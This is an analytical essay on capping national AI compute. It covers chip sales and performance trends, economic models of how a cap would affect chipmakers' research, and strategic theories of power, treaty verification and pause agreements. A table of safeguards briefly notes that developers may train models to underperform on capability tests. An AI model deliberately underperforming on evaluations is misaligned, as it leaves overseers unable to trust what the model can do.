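Shares of compute are only a rough guide to what countries can do with AI. Everlyn and colleagues place China "at the frontier of the global model race", though it has about a tenth of the world's compute. Stanford HAI gives a similar example from the United States, where the small model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (weights).

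These comparisons concern the quality of individual models, but a state with seven times the compute can also run seven times as many copies of an equally good model. That might matter more in a war or a research race than a few points on a benchmark, though how much more is a guess, because none of these datasets measures military strength, bargaining power or economic output.

A correlation between compute and power would not show that compute makes countries powerful. The United States was the dominant power long before it had AI chips, and its wealth and alliances helped it acquire them. To isolate the effect of compute, researchers would need to study countries whose compute stocks changed for reasons unrelated to their power. Export controls come closest to causing such changes, but the United States chose their targets for strategic reasons.

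### Growth in chip sales

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

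Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that the world's stock of compute had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the stock grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year. At Li's rate, the third state in the example would double its 10 units and reach the ceiling in about nine months, if it could buy chips as freely as everyone else.

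Epoch AI uses Nvidia's AI revenue and the price of each chip model to estimate how many chips the company has sold. It checks the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of its Blackwell generation through October 2025. Some of the prices are estimates, and a chip can take weeks or months to go from delivery to use.

Sales are also a poor measure of demand. According to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the US think tank CNAS, chip production became the factor limiting new AI compute in 2026. If so, a mild cap might at first only reduce unmet demand, and chipmakers would lose sales only once that demand ran out.

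Growth in compute sold comes from both more chips and better ones. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled the compute it shipped between the second and third quarters of its 2026 financial year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. It shipped about 65% more chips, so the average chip was about 20% faster.

### How much better each chip gets

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measures how fast individual chips improved by fitting trends to the specifications and release prices of Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025.

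| Feature of the chip | Time to double | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in 16-bit arithmetic | 1.43 years | 62% |
| Speed in 32-bit arithmetic | 1.67 years | 51% |
| Speed in 64-bit arithmetic | 2.05 to 3.79 years | 20% to 40% |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29 to 3.41 years | 23% |
| Release price | 5.03 years | 15% |
| Power consumption | 15 years | 5% |

Dividing the trend in 16-bit speed by the trend in price or power suggests that speed per dollar doubles roughly every two years and speed per watt roughly every 19 months. The newest top chips do worse than this on cost, because the price and power of each year's best chip have risen almost twice as fast as those of Nvidia's whole data-centre range.

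If the 62% trend held for all AI chips, better designs would account for about half of the recent growth in compute sold, and sales of more chips would account for the rest (1.62 × 1.54 ≈ 2.5). At that pace, a state with a cap on its number of chips could more than quadruple its compute by replacing all of them after three years.

Policy can change the quality of a country's chips faster than engineering does. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that recent changes to American export controls could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. At the trend rate for 16-bit performance, engineers would need about four years to achieve an equal improvement.

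The estimated pace depends heavily on what researchers include. "Huang's law", a popular claim about how fast Nvidia's chips improve, compares older chips doing 16-bit arithmetic with newer ones doing 4-bit, and it implies nearly twice the growth that Del Sozzo and colleagues find. Some studies that include less widely used devices put yearly growth 26 to 37 percentage points lower.

Peak speed also leaves out much of what makes a chip useful, such as memory and communication between chips. Li used an index that accounts for both and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. A state could therefore gain a good deal from better memory and networking without exceeding a ceiling on FLOP/s.

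### Chip progress under a cap

All these trends come from a market without a cap on total compute, so they cannot show how fast chips would have improved under one. The table does suggest that buyers influence which features improve. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit arithmetic, which most AI work does not, and its speed has improved much more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that 64-bit units became a lower priority for Nvidia. This fits directed innovation, but it concerns how Nvidia divided its effort between two groups of customers, not how much total effort it would have made with fewer customers.

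Chip progress might slow even without a limit on compute. Nvidia added 16-bit hardware in 2016 and circuits specialised for AI in 2017, and both were one-time changes. Del Sozzo and colleagues also find it implausible that chips can keep gaining speed by using ever shorter numbers. A slowdown after a treaty took effect might therefore have another cause. A treaty would probably affect chipmakers' research budgets sooner than chip speeds, since a new design takes years to reach the market.

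## Economic theory: what a cap does to the incentive to build better chips

How much a cap would reduce chipmakers' research depends on how closely research follows sales. Economists have studied this link most for medicines, because the market for a drug often grows or shrinks for reasons unrelated to research. But chips differ from medicines in that very few firms sell them, and every new chip has to compete with the old ones customers already own.

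### Research follows sales

A better product costs the same to design whether ten customers buy it or ten million, so a larger market makes the design more worthwhile. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, turned this idea into a model. The firm with the best product earns a profit each year until a rival overtakes it, so being ahead is worth:

yearly profit ÷ (interest rate + rate at which rivals overtake)

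Anyone may enter the race, and firms keep adding research until the last dollar brings in only a dollar of expected value. Rearranging gives the pace of innovation:

innovations per year = innovations per research dollar × yearly profit − interest rate

A larger market raises the profit from innovation and therefore its pace. If the market is small enough, nobody does any research.

Testing this is hard because a good drug creates its own market. Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem by tracking the ageing of America's baby boomers between 1970 and 2000. The markets for drugs taken mostly by young people shrank, those for the middle-aged grew, and the arrival of new drugs shifted in the same direction. A 1% rise in the potential market, which depends only on population and income, led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs. Actual sales also rose by about 4%, so new drugs increased roughly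 in proportion to sales.

The elasticity here, meaning the percentage change in innovation for each 1% change in revenue, is about 1. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2014) used newer data on worldwide sales and found an elasticity of only 0.23, or one extra drug for every $2.5 billion of extra revenue. *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues, 2025) reviewed these and other studies, all of which found a positive effect, and put the elasticity at 0.25 to 1.5 for American revenues.

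The effect also appears outside medicine. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2022), in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation*, studied French manufacturers whose foreign demand rose or fell for reasons outside the firms' control. They estimated an elasticity of 0.81 for patents on new inventions. Sales changed immediately, but patents took two to five years to respond, and the patent response came entirely from firms with above-median productivity. The leading chip designers would presumably be in that group.

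Basic science may be less sensitive to market size. In 2006 Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, began to cover prescription drugs, which enlarged the market for their medicines. *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins) found that the larger market had no causal effect on biomedical research over the following decade. If chips are similar, a cap would reduce product development at chipmakers well before it affected university work on new kinds of transistor.

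### Freezing the world's stock

Suppose the world holds 100 units of compute and the stock multiplies by 2.5 each year, close to the recent pace. Chipmakers then expect to sell 150 units over the next year, bringing the stock to 250. If a treaty freezes the stock at 100 and chips last five years, owners replace a fifth of them each year. Sales fall to 20 units, 87% less than chipmakers expected.

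This assumes that the freeze binds every state, that revenue is proportional to the compute sold and that prices stay the same. It also compares sales under the freeze with future sales that chipmakers had expected. In the year before the freeze, the stock grew from 40 units to 100, so chipmakers sold 60, and sales fall by 67% from that level. Expected revenue should guide decisions about research, but a company that had staffed its laboratories for sales of 60 units would not need to dismiss 87% of its researchers.

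Twenty units is only the long-run average, and the first years would be much worse. Epoch AI points out that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the world's compute, so few chips would be near the end of their lives when the freeze began. If the stock had always grown 2.5-fold a year and every chip lasted exactly five years, chipmakers would sell these replacements:

| Year of the freeze | Units sold |
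|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 60 |

In the first three years of the freeze combined, chipmakers would sell a quarter of what they had sold in the year before it. Even profitable companies might struggle to fund a new design while sales were that low. Under a five-year limit like the one Finke proposes, sales would stay low for most of the treaty's term, and orders would recover just as it ended.

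Chipmakers might prepare for the recovery, though not necessarily early. In Acemoglu and Linn's basic model, firms do no research ahead of a market's growth, because a rival would overtake them before the customers arrived. In their data, however, the arrival of drugs with new active ingredients depended on both the current size of the market and its size five years later.

To turn lost revenue into lost research, raise the share of revenue that remains (0.133) to the power of the elasticity. With an elasticity of 1, research spending falls by 87%, in line with revenue. With an elasticity of 0.5, the share of research that remains is the square root of 0.133, or 0.37, so spending falls by 63%. (Halving 87% would give a fall of only 43%, but that shortcut works only for small changes.)

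No study has observed a fall this large in an otherwise healthy market. Filson and colleagues warn against projecting elasticities beyond the data and expect larger cuts to do disproportionate harm. In one simulation they review, the elasticity is roughly 0.6 when drug prices fall by 10% to 25% and 1.4 when they fall by 40% to 50%, partly because a low enough price leaves no profit on any sale. That would matter less under a compute cap, which cuts the number of chips sold but not necessarily the profit on each.

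The simple model also predicts that innovation would fall by a larger proportion than total profit, even if profit per sale did not fall. At an interest rate of 10%, an 87% fall in total profit would slow new chip generations from one a year to one every 21 years. That is surely too pessimistic, because the model assumes that every research dollar is equally productive. In practice, companies would cut their least promising projects first.

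Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, allow for diminishing returns. They built a model of the market for personal-computer processors and fitted it to data from 1993 to 2004. Intel spent an average of 11% of its revenue on research and AMD 20%, and these shares stayed fairly constant, which suggests that research spending had an elasticity near 1. In the model, the chance that a firm improves its chip by one step in a given quarter is:

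a × research spending ÷ (1 + a × research spending)

Here *a* measures how productive the spending is. If Intel had been a monopolist, it would have spent about $1.67 billion a quarter for a 62% chance of improvement. Cutting that spending by 63% would lower the chance to 38%, so chips would improve about 40% more slowly. Cutting it by 87% would lower the chance to 18%, so chips would improve about 71% more slowly. These figures apply a model of old desktop processors well outside the range of its data, but they are probably a better guide than assuming that progress falls in proportion to spending.

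### Few sellers and many old chips

When there are few sellers, a firm's incentive to innovate also depends on what it already earns. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, explain that a firm compares its profit after an innovation with its profit without one. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 billion from its current chip and could earn $130 billion from a better one. It would gain $30 billion, while a newcomer with the same design would gain $130 billion. Economists call this the replacement effect because the monopolist would partly be replacing its own profits.

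A cap changes the monopolist's profit from both the old design and the better one. In an invented example, if owners bought chips only to replace worn-out ones, the old design might earn $13 billion and the better one $17 billion, so the gain from innovating would shrink from $30 billion without a cap to $4 billion. But if owners scrapped working chips to buy the better design, it might earn $60 billion, and the gain would rise to $47 billion. A smaller market can therefore make innovation more attractive when the old product stops selling.

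Joseph Schumpeter argued the opposite in 1943: firms innovate to win a temporary monopoly, and tough competition removes both that reward and the money for research. A cap that left chipmakers with fewer sales but higher prices might therefore do little damage, especially if governments shared out production quotas, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. Griffith and Van Reenen cite a study of every prosecuted American cartel, which found more innovation while the cartels operated than after the authorities broke them up. The study's explanation is that cartel profits eased the firms' financial constraints. But with chip sales down by 87%, prices would have to rise 7.5-fold just to keep revenue steady.

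Incumbents also have a defensive reason to innovate, since a monopolist loses more by sharing its market than a newcomer gains by entering. A small market that cannot grow would attract fewer newcomers, which would weaken this motive.

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues tried to reconcile Arrow with Schumpeter. Using patents from 311 British companies, they found that innovation first rises with competition and then falls, forming an upside-down U. Rivals with similar technology innovate to get ahead of each other, but a firm that has fallen behind gives up if catching up would bring little profit. Patenting peaked where profits, after subtracting the cost of capital, were about 5% of sales. Later findings vary, from a positive relationship in Spain to a negative one in the United States. Griffith and Van Reenen judge that the upside-down U "has held up reasonably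 well".

Nvidia's profit margins are far above 5%, so on this curve more competition in AI chips would speed up innovation. A cap could produce more competition if chipmakers with idle capacity fought over the few replacement orders. It could also drive out the weaker chipmakers, or protect them all with quotas. The theory doesn't predict which of these outcomes is more likely.

Goettler and Gordon's model suits the chip industry better because it accounts for the chips customers already own. Processors barely wear out, so a chipmaker's past sales compete with its new products. By 2004, 82% of personal-computer purchases were replacements. Goettler and Gordon calculate that Intel would have innovated 4.2% faster without AMD, because a monopolist still has to persuade customers to upgrade and can charge them more when they do. The result would reverse if enough first-time buyers were entering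 the market.

A freeze would make every purchase a replacement. In the model, losing first-time buyers makes a monopolist innovate more, because it then depends on upgrades, but makes two close rivals innovate less. The smaller market also discourages innovation in both cases, so the net effect on a monopolist is unclear in principle, while close rivals would certainly slow down. The AI chip market lies between these cases, with one dominant designer and several large followers. But the size of the market left under a cap is likely to matter much more than who competes in it, because the number of sellers has an effect of around 4%, while lost sales cause a fall of 40% or more.

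### What the cap counts

Even a smaller research budget can produce large improvements in whatever buyers most want. Acemoglu and Linn describe a study of air conditioners sold by the American retailer Sears. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical model became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. Over the next decade, after energy prices had risen, it became much more efficient while its cost barely changed. Processors have gone through a similar shift. Goettler and Gordon note that buyers of desktop computers cared about speed, but the growth of laptops and server farms drew attention to power consumption.

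Under a cap, owners would pay most for features that let them do more without using more of their allowance, so the direction of chip research would depend on the unit the treaty uses to measure compute. The last column of the table is based on the assumptions that every owner keeps buying the newest chips and that chips improve at the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured.

| What the cap counts | What owners would pay more for | Growth in permitted computing speed after five years |
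|---|---|---|
| Chips | More speed and memory in each chip | About 11-fold |
| Megawatts | More speed per watt | About 9-fold |
| FLOP/s | Lower prices, smaller electricity bills, better memory and networking | None |
| FLOP in one training run | Faster and cheaper running of finished models | No limit on total speed |

A cap on the number of chips gives chipmakers the strongest reason to keep making them faster. It also encourages them to pack several chips into one, so the treaty would need a strict definition of a chip. Owners would replace working chips early if new ones were much faster. If they did so every two years, sales in the earlier example would be 50 units a year, or 67% below expectations instead of 87%.

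Under a ceiling on FLOP/s, faster chips use up more of the allowance, so owners would probably keep their old chips longer. If chips lasted eight years, sales would be 92% below expectations. Chipmakers could still help customers make better use of their chips. If training achieves 30% of peak speed, reaching 100% would slightly more than triple a developer's output, but no chip design could raise output further without breaking the ceiling.

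A ceiling in H100-equivalents, such as the 16 in MIRI's draft, has the same effect as a limit on FLOP/s, though it sounds like a limit on the number of chips. Negotiators could easily choose this unit because it is convenient for measurement, without noticing that it removes most of the reward for designing faster chips.

Power use is easier to observe from outside than chips or their speed. A cap in megawatts would reward efficient chips, which the Sears example suggests engineers can deliver when buyers want them. But it would disadvantage countries with less efficient chips, such as China.

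Limiting the FLOP in a training run would affect chip sales the least, because companies could still buy any number of chips. Chipmakers would probably put more effort into memory and other features that help trained models run quickly. Their total revenue might hardly change unless the limit made AI models so much worse that customers lost interest.

### Whether efficiency research would fill the gap

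A supporter of limits could use those air conditioners to answer the charge that limits stifle innovation. Scarcity made engineers more inventive, and a shortage of compute might do the same. Acemoglu and Linn also cite a study of patents that found a strong link between energy prices and energy-saving inventions.

But the air conditioners stopped getting cheaper when they became more efficient. Manufacturers seem to have shifted their effort from cutting prices to improving efficiency, and nobody was capping the number of air conditioners. A compute cap would redirect research too, but it would also shrink the research budget. Suppose a chipmaker now spends a fifth of its research budget on efficiency. If the budget fell by 63%, the chipmaker would have to spend 55% of what remained on efficiency to keep that research at its current level. If the budget fell by 87%, even spending all of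 it on efficiency would not be enough.

The customers might make up some of the difference. A company that cannot add chips can serve more users only by getting more from the chips it has, and its income does not depend on how many it buys. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, so they could recover the cost of a better design by using it themselves. AI developers could also write more efficient software. Research into efficiency would therefore probably rise across the AI industry, even if it fell at companies that mainly sell chips.

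### How innovation erodes a cap

Efficiency research makes a cap less burdensome but also less effective. Under a fixed ceiling on the number of chips, a state whose chips kept improving at the past rate would have 11 times as much compute five years after signing. If lost sales slowed that progress by 40%, it would still have about four times as much, and if they slowed it by 71%, twice as much.

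Negotiators could respond by lowering the cap. At the past rate of improvement, they would have to cut the permitted number of chips by 38% each year to hold total speed constant. Buyers would soon realise that faster chips lead to smaller allowances, and they would stop paying extra for speed. The cap would then be, in effect, a limit on FLOP/s. A treaty that stops each state's compute from growing therefore cannot keep rewarding faster chips for long.

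Better algorithms are a greater threat because they weaken every kind of cap, including one on FLOP/s. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a state could do as much with its chips as it could have done with 243 times as many at the start. A cap might slow the trend, since researchers need compute to test new methods. But some would work harder on algorithms because they could not buy more chips.

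Erosion could also reopen the gap between states that a cap was supposed to close. Two countries might have the same number of chips, but one can afford to replace them every two years and the other every five. If chips become 62% faster each year, the richer country will have about 70% more compute, even though both comply with the same cap. A limit on FLOP/s would prevent this, but it would also remove the incentive to build faster chips.

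### Buyers outside the cap

Another possible reply is that chipmakers would find other customers. This reply is strong if the cap applies to training runs, since running finished models already takes most of the world's AI compute. Even under a cap on national stocks, chipmakers could still sell to countries below their ceilings, and demand from video games, phones and scientific computing would remain.

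Suppose half of a chipmaker's revenue comes from products that the cap does not cover. If the other half falls by 87%, total revenue falls by 43%. Research then falls by 43% if the elasticity is 1, or by 25% if it is 0.5.

Research follows each market separately. In the drug data, the growing number of middle-aged patients did not lead to new medicines for the young. A chipmaker that lost its AI customers might survive on sales of video game chips and still have little reason to design a better AI chip. Nvidia's neglect of 64-bit arithmetic shows how quickly a company loses interest in features its main customers do not need. Spillovers would be larger in manufacturing, because phone processors and AI chips can come from the same production lines. A more advanced process funded by phone sales would improve AI chips too.

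Chipmakers would also wait longer for sales to lagging countries if the leader had to give up chips. In the earlier example with a common ceiling of 20 units, the leader has to dispose of 55, while the other two states have room for only 15 more in total. The leader's second-hand chips could fill all of that room. That would be good for equality, since the lagging states might get the chips cheaply, but chipmakers would sell almost nothing new until the old chips wore out. Destroying the surplus would let chipmakers supply those 15 units, but the countries that a limit is meant to help would pay more for them.

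### When slower chips are the aim

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research on faster chips in any case, partly to keep secret data centres easy to find, so MIRI would not see it as a drawback that a cap discourages such research. On MIRI's view, the market-size effect would achieve part of the treaty's aim without inspectors in the laboratories.

A cap would slow some kinds of chip research more than others. If basic research continued regardless of sales, as biomedical research did after the Medicare reform, knowledge would accumulate while products did not improve. A chipmaker or government that later decided to use that knowledge could make several years' progress quickly. Slower commercial research would also delay better chips for hospitals and weather forecasters, who pose no danger.

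The reply is weaker when the purpose of the limit is equality between states. At past rates, the computing speed a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a country with a fixed yearly budget could buy 5.7 times as much compute five years from now as it can today. If progress slowed by 40%, it could buy 2.9 times as much, and if by 71%, only 1.7 times. The slowdown would mostly hurt countries still trying to reach their ceilings. A leading state already at its ceiling in FLOP/s would lose little, because it could not use the extra speed.

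## Strategic models: what a cap does to the leading state's power

A common ceiling would take compute away from the leading state, but compute is only one possible source of its power over others. Its economy may be larger, other countries may depend on its companies for supplies, and it may be better at putting new technology to use. A cap would affect these advantages very differently.

### Whether open trade needs a hegemon

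According to hegemonic stability theory, the world economy stays open when one state is powerful enough to keep it open. Cohen (2008), in *International Political Economy*, ranks the economist Charles Kindleberger first among the theory's founders, ahead of the political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner. Kindleberger blamed the depth of the Great Depression on the lack of a leading state. Britain could no longer lend in a crisis and keep its markets open, and the United States was unwilling to.

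*State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (Krasner, 1976) explains why a hegemon would want open trade. A large, advanced economy would lose relatively little by closing its borders to trade, because trade is a small part of its income and its workers can move between industries. Its smaller partners would lose far more, so the hegemon can get its way by threatening to close. Krasner expected closed trade among a few large states at different levels of development, because each would gain only modestly from opening up and the less developed ones would become vulnerable to the others.

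A common ceiling would push the AI economy from the first situation towards the second. In the earlier example, a leader with 75 of the world's 100 units of compute can offer other states cheap AI services and threaten to withdraw them. If a cap left it with 20 units and the next two states with 15 and 10, it would have much less to offer or withdraw. If Krasner is right, the three states might keep their chips and models largely to themselves. Small states with no compute of their own could then find it harder to buy access than they do today, even though the gap between the large states would be smaller.

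The historical support for the theory is mixed. Krasner compared six periods since 1820 and found that hegemony fully explained the openness of trade in only three of them. Keohane (2011) stresses this weakness in *Problematic Lucidity*. The United States raised tariffs in the 1920s and 1930s, when it was already the largest economy. Britain kept to free trade until the First World War, although its relative position had peaked around 1880. Krasner argues that this happened because earlier policies had strengthened domestic groups that resisted change. American influence over AI might similarly outlast an American lead in compute by decades.

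Gilpin's version of the theory suggests that a cap could even prolong hegemony. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), he argued that dominance erodes because the leader spends more and more defending its position while technology spreads to rivals. A treaty that froze every state's share of compute would spare the leader much of the cost of staying ahead.

### Parity and the risk of war

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued in 1958 that peace is most secure when the dominant state is far stronger than everyone else. In his power transition theory, war becomes likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing order approaches the leader in strength. Balance-of-power theorists believe the opposite, that equally strong states deter each other. A common ceiling on compute would bring a challenger close to parity as soon as the leader complied, without the decades of growth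 this usually takes.

Organski thought national power depended mainly on population, economic productivity and the government's ability to mobilise both. Equal compute would therefore not make two states equally powerful unless AI came to do most of the work in the economy. A challenger that helped to write the treaty might have fewer grievances. If the leader imposed a tiered cap instead, the challenger would be less able to fight but would have more grievances.

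### Chokepoints that a cap would leave in place

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, trace a state's power to its position in economic networks. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers prefer to join the bank or platform that already has the most connections. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. It may also be able to cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

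A state needs suitable laws and institutions at home to collect information through a network or cut other countries off from it. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could do both as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could collect information without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off. A hub's power can also reach companies far from it. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, some of which might have had no presence in America.

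The chip supply chain has several such hubs, including ASML, TSMC and Nvidia. A ceiling changes how many chips each state holds but not whose permission it needs to replace them. Suppose two states hold 20 units each, but one makes its own chips and the other imports all of its chips from the first. If a fifth of the original chips wear out each year, an embargo would leave the importer with 16 units after one year and 8 after three. *AI Sovereignty* therefore proposes measuring both a nation's total compute and the share that comes from sovereign sources. It compares a country that relies on foreign infrastructure to an air force operating from borrowed aircraft carriers.

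A treaty would also create new hubs. Inspectors would learn where every large cluster was, and the body that granted exemptions would control access to compute. In the MIRI draft, an American and Chinese council would have that control. A treaty that equalised holdings but left American export licensing alone would reduce the American lead in compute while preserving much of the power that came with it. Farrell and Newman expect such networks to resist change for years, though not forever.

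### When adoption matters more than the frontier

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, throughout their economies, rather than by leading in a new technology. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial power because it spread new machinery across many more industries. In the 1980s Japan excelled at making electronics, while American businesses were better at adopting computers. In Ding's account, a country most needs a large supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to new uses.

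*Superintelligence Strategy* also predicts that successful adoption will help determine national strength, but it puts more emphasis on hardware. It argues that AI chips could become the main measure of economic power, because a collection of capable AI agents can stand in for a skilled workforce. A country would then need more chips and fewer engineers to put AI to use.

If Ding is right, a limit on training runs would barely affect the leading state's power, because its companies could still run permitted models in every office and factory. A cap on total compute would directly limit how widely they could use those models. Even with equal compute, one state could be much more powerful than another if it had many more engineers to apply it, and a treaty cannot easily equalise skills.

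### Guarantees of balance and of sovereignty

If a narrower gap in compute does not ensure a narrower gap in power, states may want other assurances. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie list seven ways to keep AI from upsetting the balance of power.

| Guarantee | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cap the model size, data or FLOP used in training | Algorithms keep improving, and faster where there is more compute |
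| Cap total data-centre compute | A state with more efficient algorithms can still pull ahead |
| Cap models' scores on tests of ability | Developers may train models to underperform |
| Share the leading models | Enforcing this through hardware requires a trusted third party |
| Give states a veto over each other's AI development | One bloc can hold up the others |
| Do all frontier research in one international project | States would have to give up their own projects |
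| Keep armed forces near their current size | Cyberattacks or better strategy may need no new weapons |

Under the cap on training alone, a state with spare chips can still use them to run AI researchers, which improve its algorithms and therefore the models that the treaty allows. The cap on total compute slows this feedback by limiting the state's whole stock of chips. Governments could enforce it by tracking chips through the supply chain, without adding special hardware to each one.

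Sharing models could reduce the leader's power over chokepoints. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes tamper-proof chips on which a leading state could install its model for another state to use. The recipient could not copy or alter the model, and the leader could not monitor its use or take it back. A cap on holdings does not give a lagging state this security.

Without a treaty, lagging states might turn to sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states expect rivals to disable any AI project that threatens to dominate them. Aarne and Petrie see the mutual veto as a "less explosive" variant.

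All seven guarantees require the leader to give something up. It would much rather offer a guarantee of sovereignty, which would reassure other states that it will not use AI to overpower them, but let it keep advancing its AI and enjoying the economic benefits of being ahead. The leader might promise never to develop technology that could defeat other states' nuclear deterrents, such as highly advanced missile defences. It might also promise not to deploy any powerful new offensive weapons.

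Lagging states have good reason to insist on balance. A promise about missile defence does not cover weapons that nobody has yet imagined. By the time the leader could build such weapons, the lagging states would be far behind and in a weak position to renegotiate. They have more military and economic leverage now, so they would want to use it before then. Checking a sovereignty guarantee could eventually mean monitoring the leader's entire research system, which the leader might find as hard to accept as a cap.

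Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to examine whether rivals would keep to an equal agreement. Preserving the balance is worth 1 to each state, winning an AI race is worth W, and losing it is worth nothing. An uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both with probability D. If the first state to cheat would otherwise win with probability P, cheating does not pay as long as

W × (1 − D) × P < 1

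If W, the value of winning, is 1.5 and D is 10%, the agreement holds as long as the first state to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. If W is 2, that limit falls to 56%.

The same condition shows when a leader would refuse to sign. If it has an 80% chance of winning without a treaty, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than an equal agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the lagging state could offer concessions, which in this example must make the treaty worth at least 8% more to the leader than an equal one. A state that is further ahead will demand more favorable terms, but a greater shared danger makes it more willing to accept equality. If the chance of catastrophe were 20%, racing would be worth only 0.96, and the leader would sign as an equal.

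The game probably overstates how stable agreements are when the danger is low, because it counts defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. A state that could tolerate defeat would be more willing to race.

### Catching a leader that has stopped

No agreement is safe if a state cannot react in time when its rival cheats. The economist Li Gan has modelled how long this response window would be if two countries agreed to pause AI development. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, capability runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader stops at 0. The follower starts six months behind, at −0.058, and if it keeps going, its progress each month is

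a × e^(γt) × 10^F + δ × (L − F)

where L is the leader's capability, F is the follower's, and t is the number of months since the pause began.

The first term represents the follower's own research, with a starting speed (a) of 0.0016. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, but that doubling the pace of research takes four times the compute. Research capacity therefore doubles every year, which makes γ about 0.058. The factor 10^F represents how much AI speeds up AI research, which is ten times as fast at capability 1 as at capability 0.

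The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader to the follower. It closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month (δ = 0.106) and stops once the follower draws level. In the first month, the follower's own research contributes about 0.0014 and diffusion contributes 0.0062, which is 81% of the total. The follower catches up in 12.0 months. It would take less than eight at the first month's speed, but diffusion slows as the gap narrows.

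Those 12 months come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, which had proposed a lag of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year. Gan chose the values of a and δ to match these targets rather than estimating the catch-up time from data. The 81% follows from the targets and the assumptions about research, and nobody has measured it.

### Why the agreement expires

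Under the agreement, both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research, and their stocks of compute keep growing. A follower that cheats later therefore starts with more research capacity. It would catch up in 8.6 months if it began cheating one year into the pause and in 5.7 months if it began after two years, even though the capability gap would be the same in both cases.

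Whether cheating pays depends on what each country stands to gain. Gan assigns these values to the possible outcomes:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

These values rest on assumptions about what governments care about. Survival is worth 1 and control over the future is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks out and the other does not respond. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. For example, a mutual pause is worth (1 − 0.1) × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative.

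If inspectors catch a cheat within the response window, the other country restarts its programme and both end up with 1.0. Let p be the chance of detection in time. Cheating is no better than complying when

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p = 2.5

which gives p = 32%. Inspectors therefore need not be very good at catching cheats to deter them, although a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

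Because findings arrive at random, halving the window doubles the monitoring needed for the same 32% chance of a finding. A country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, this is enough only if the window is at least 6.89 months long. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on at least one country would prefer no agreement.

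The date depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the last workable date is month 10.9. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, that has the same effect.

Gan also treats the leader's opportunity to cheat as constant, assuming that the follower always has 12 months to respond. If growing compute shortened this response time too, the agreement could end at month 12.4.

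### Equal rivals have less time to respond

A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up much sooner. In Gan's version of this case, the follower is still six months behind but relies entirely on its own research, which does not slow as the gap closes. It catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12.0, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the assumed cost, neither country would agree to that much monitoring at any point in the pause.

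If the countries are also equal in capability, either could pull ahead at once by cheating, so an agreement works only if a small lead is harmless. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a cheating country needs a lead equal to 12 months of full-speed progress before it can dominate, but no agreement is possible if six months is enough.

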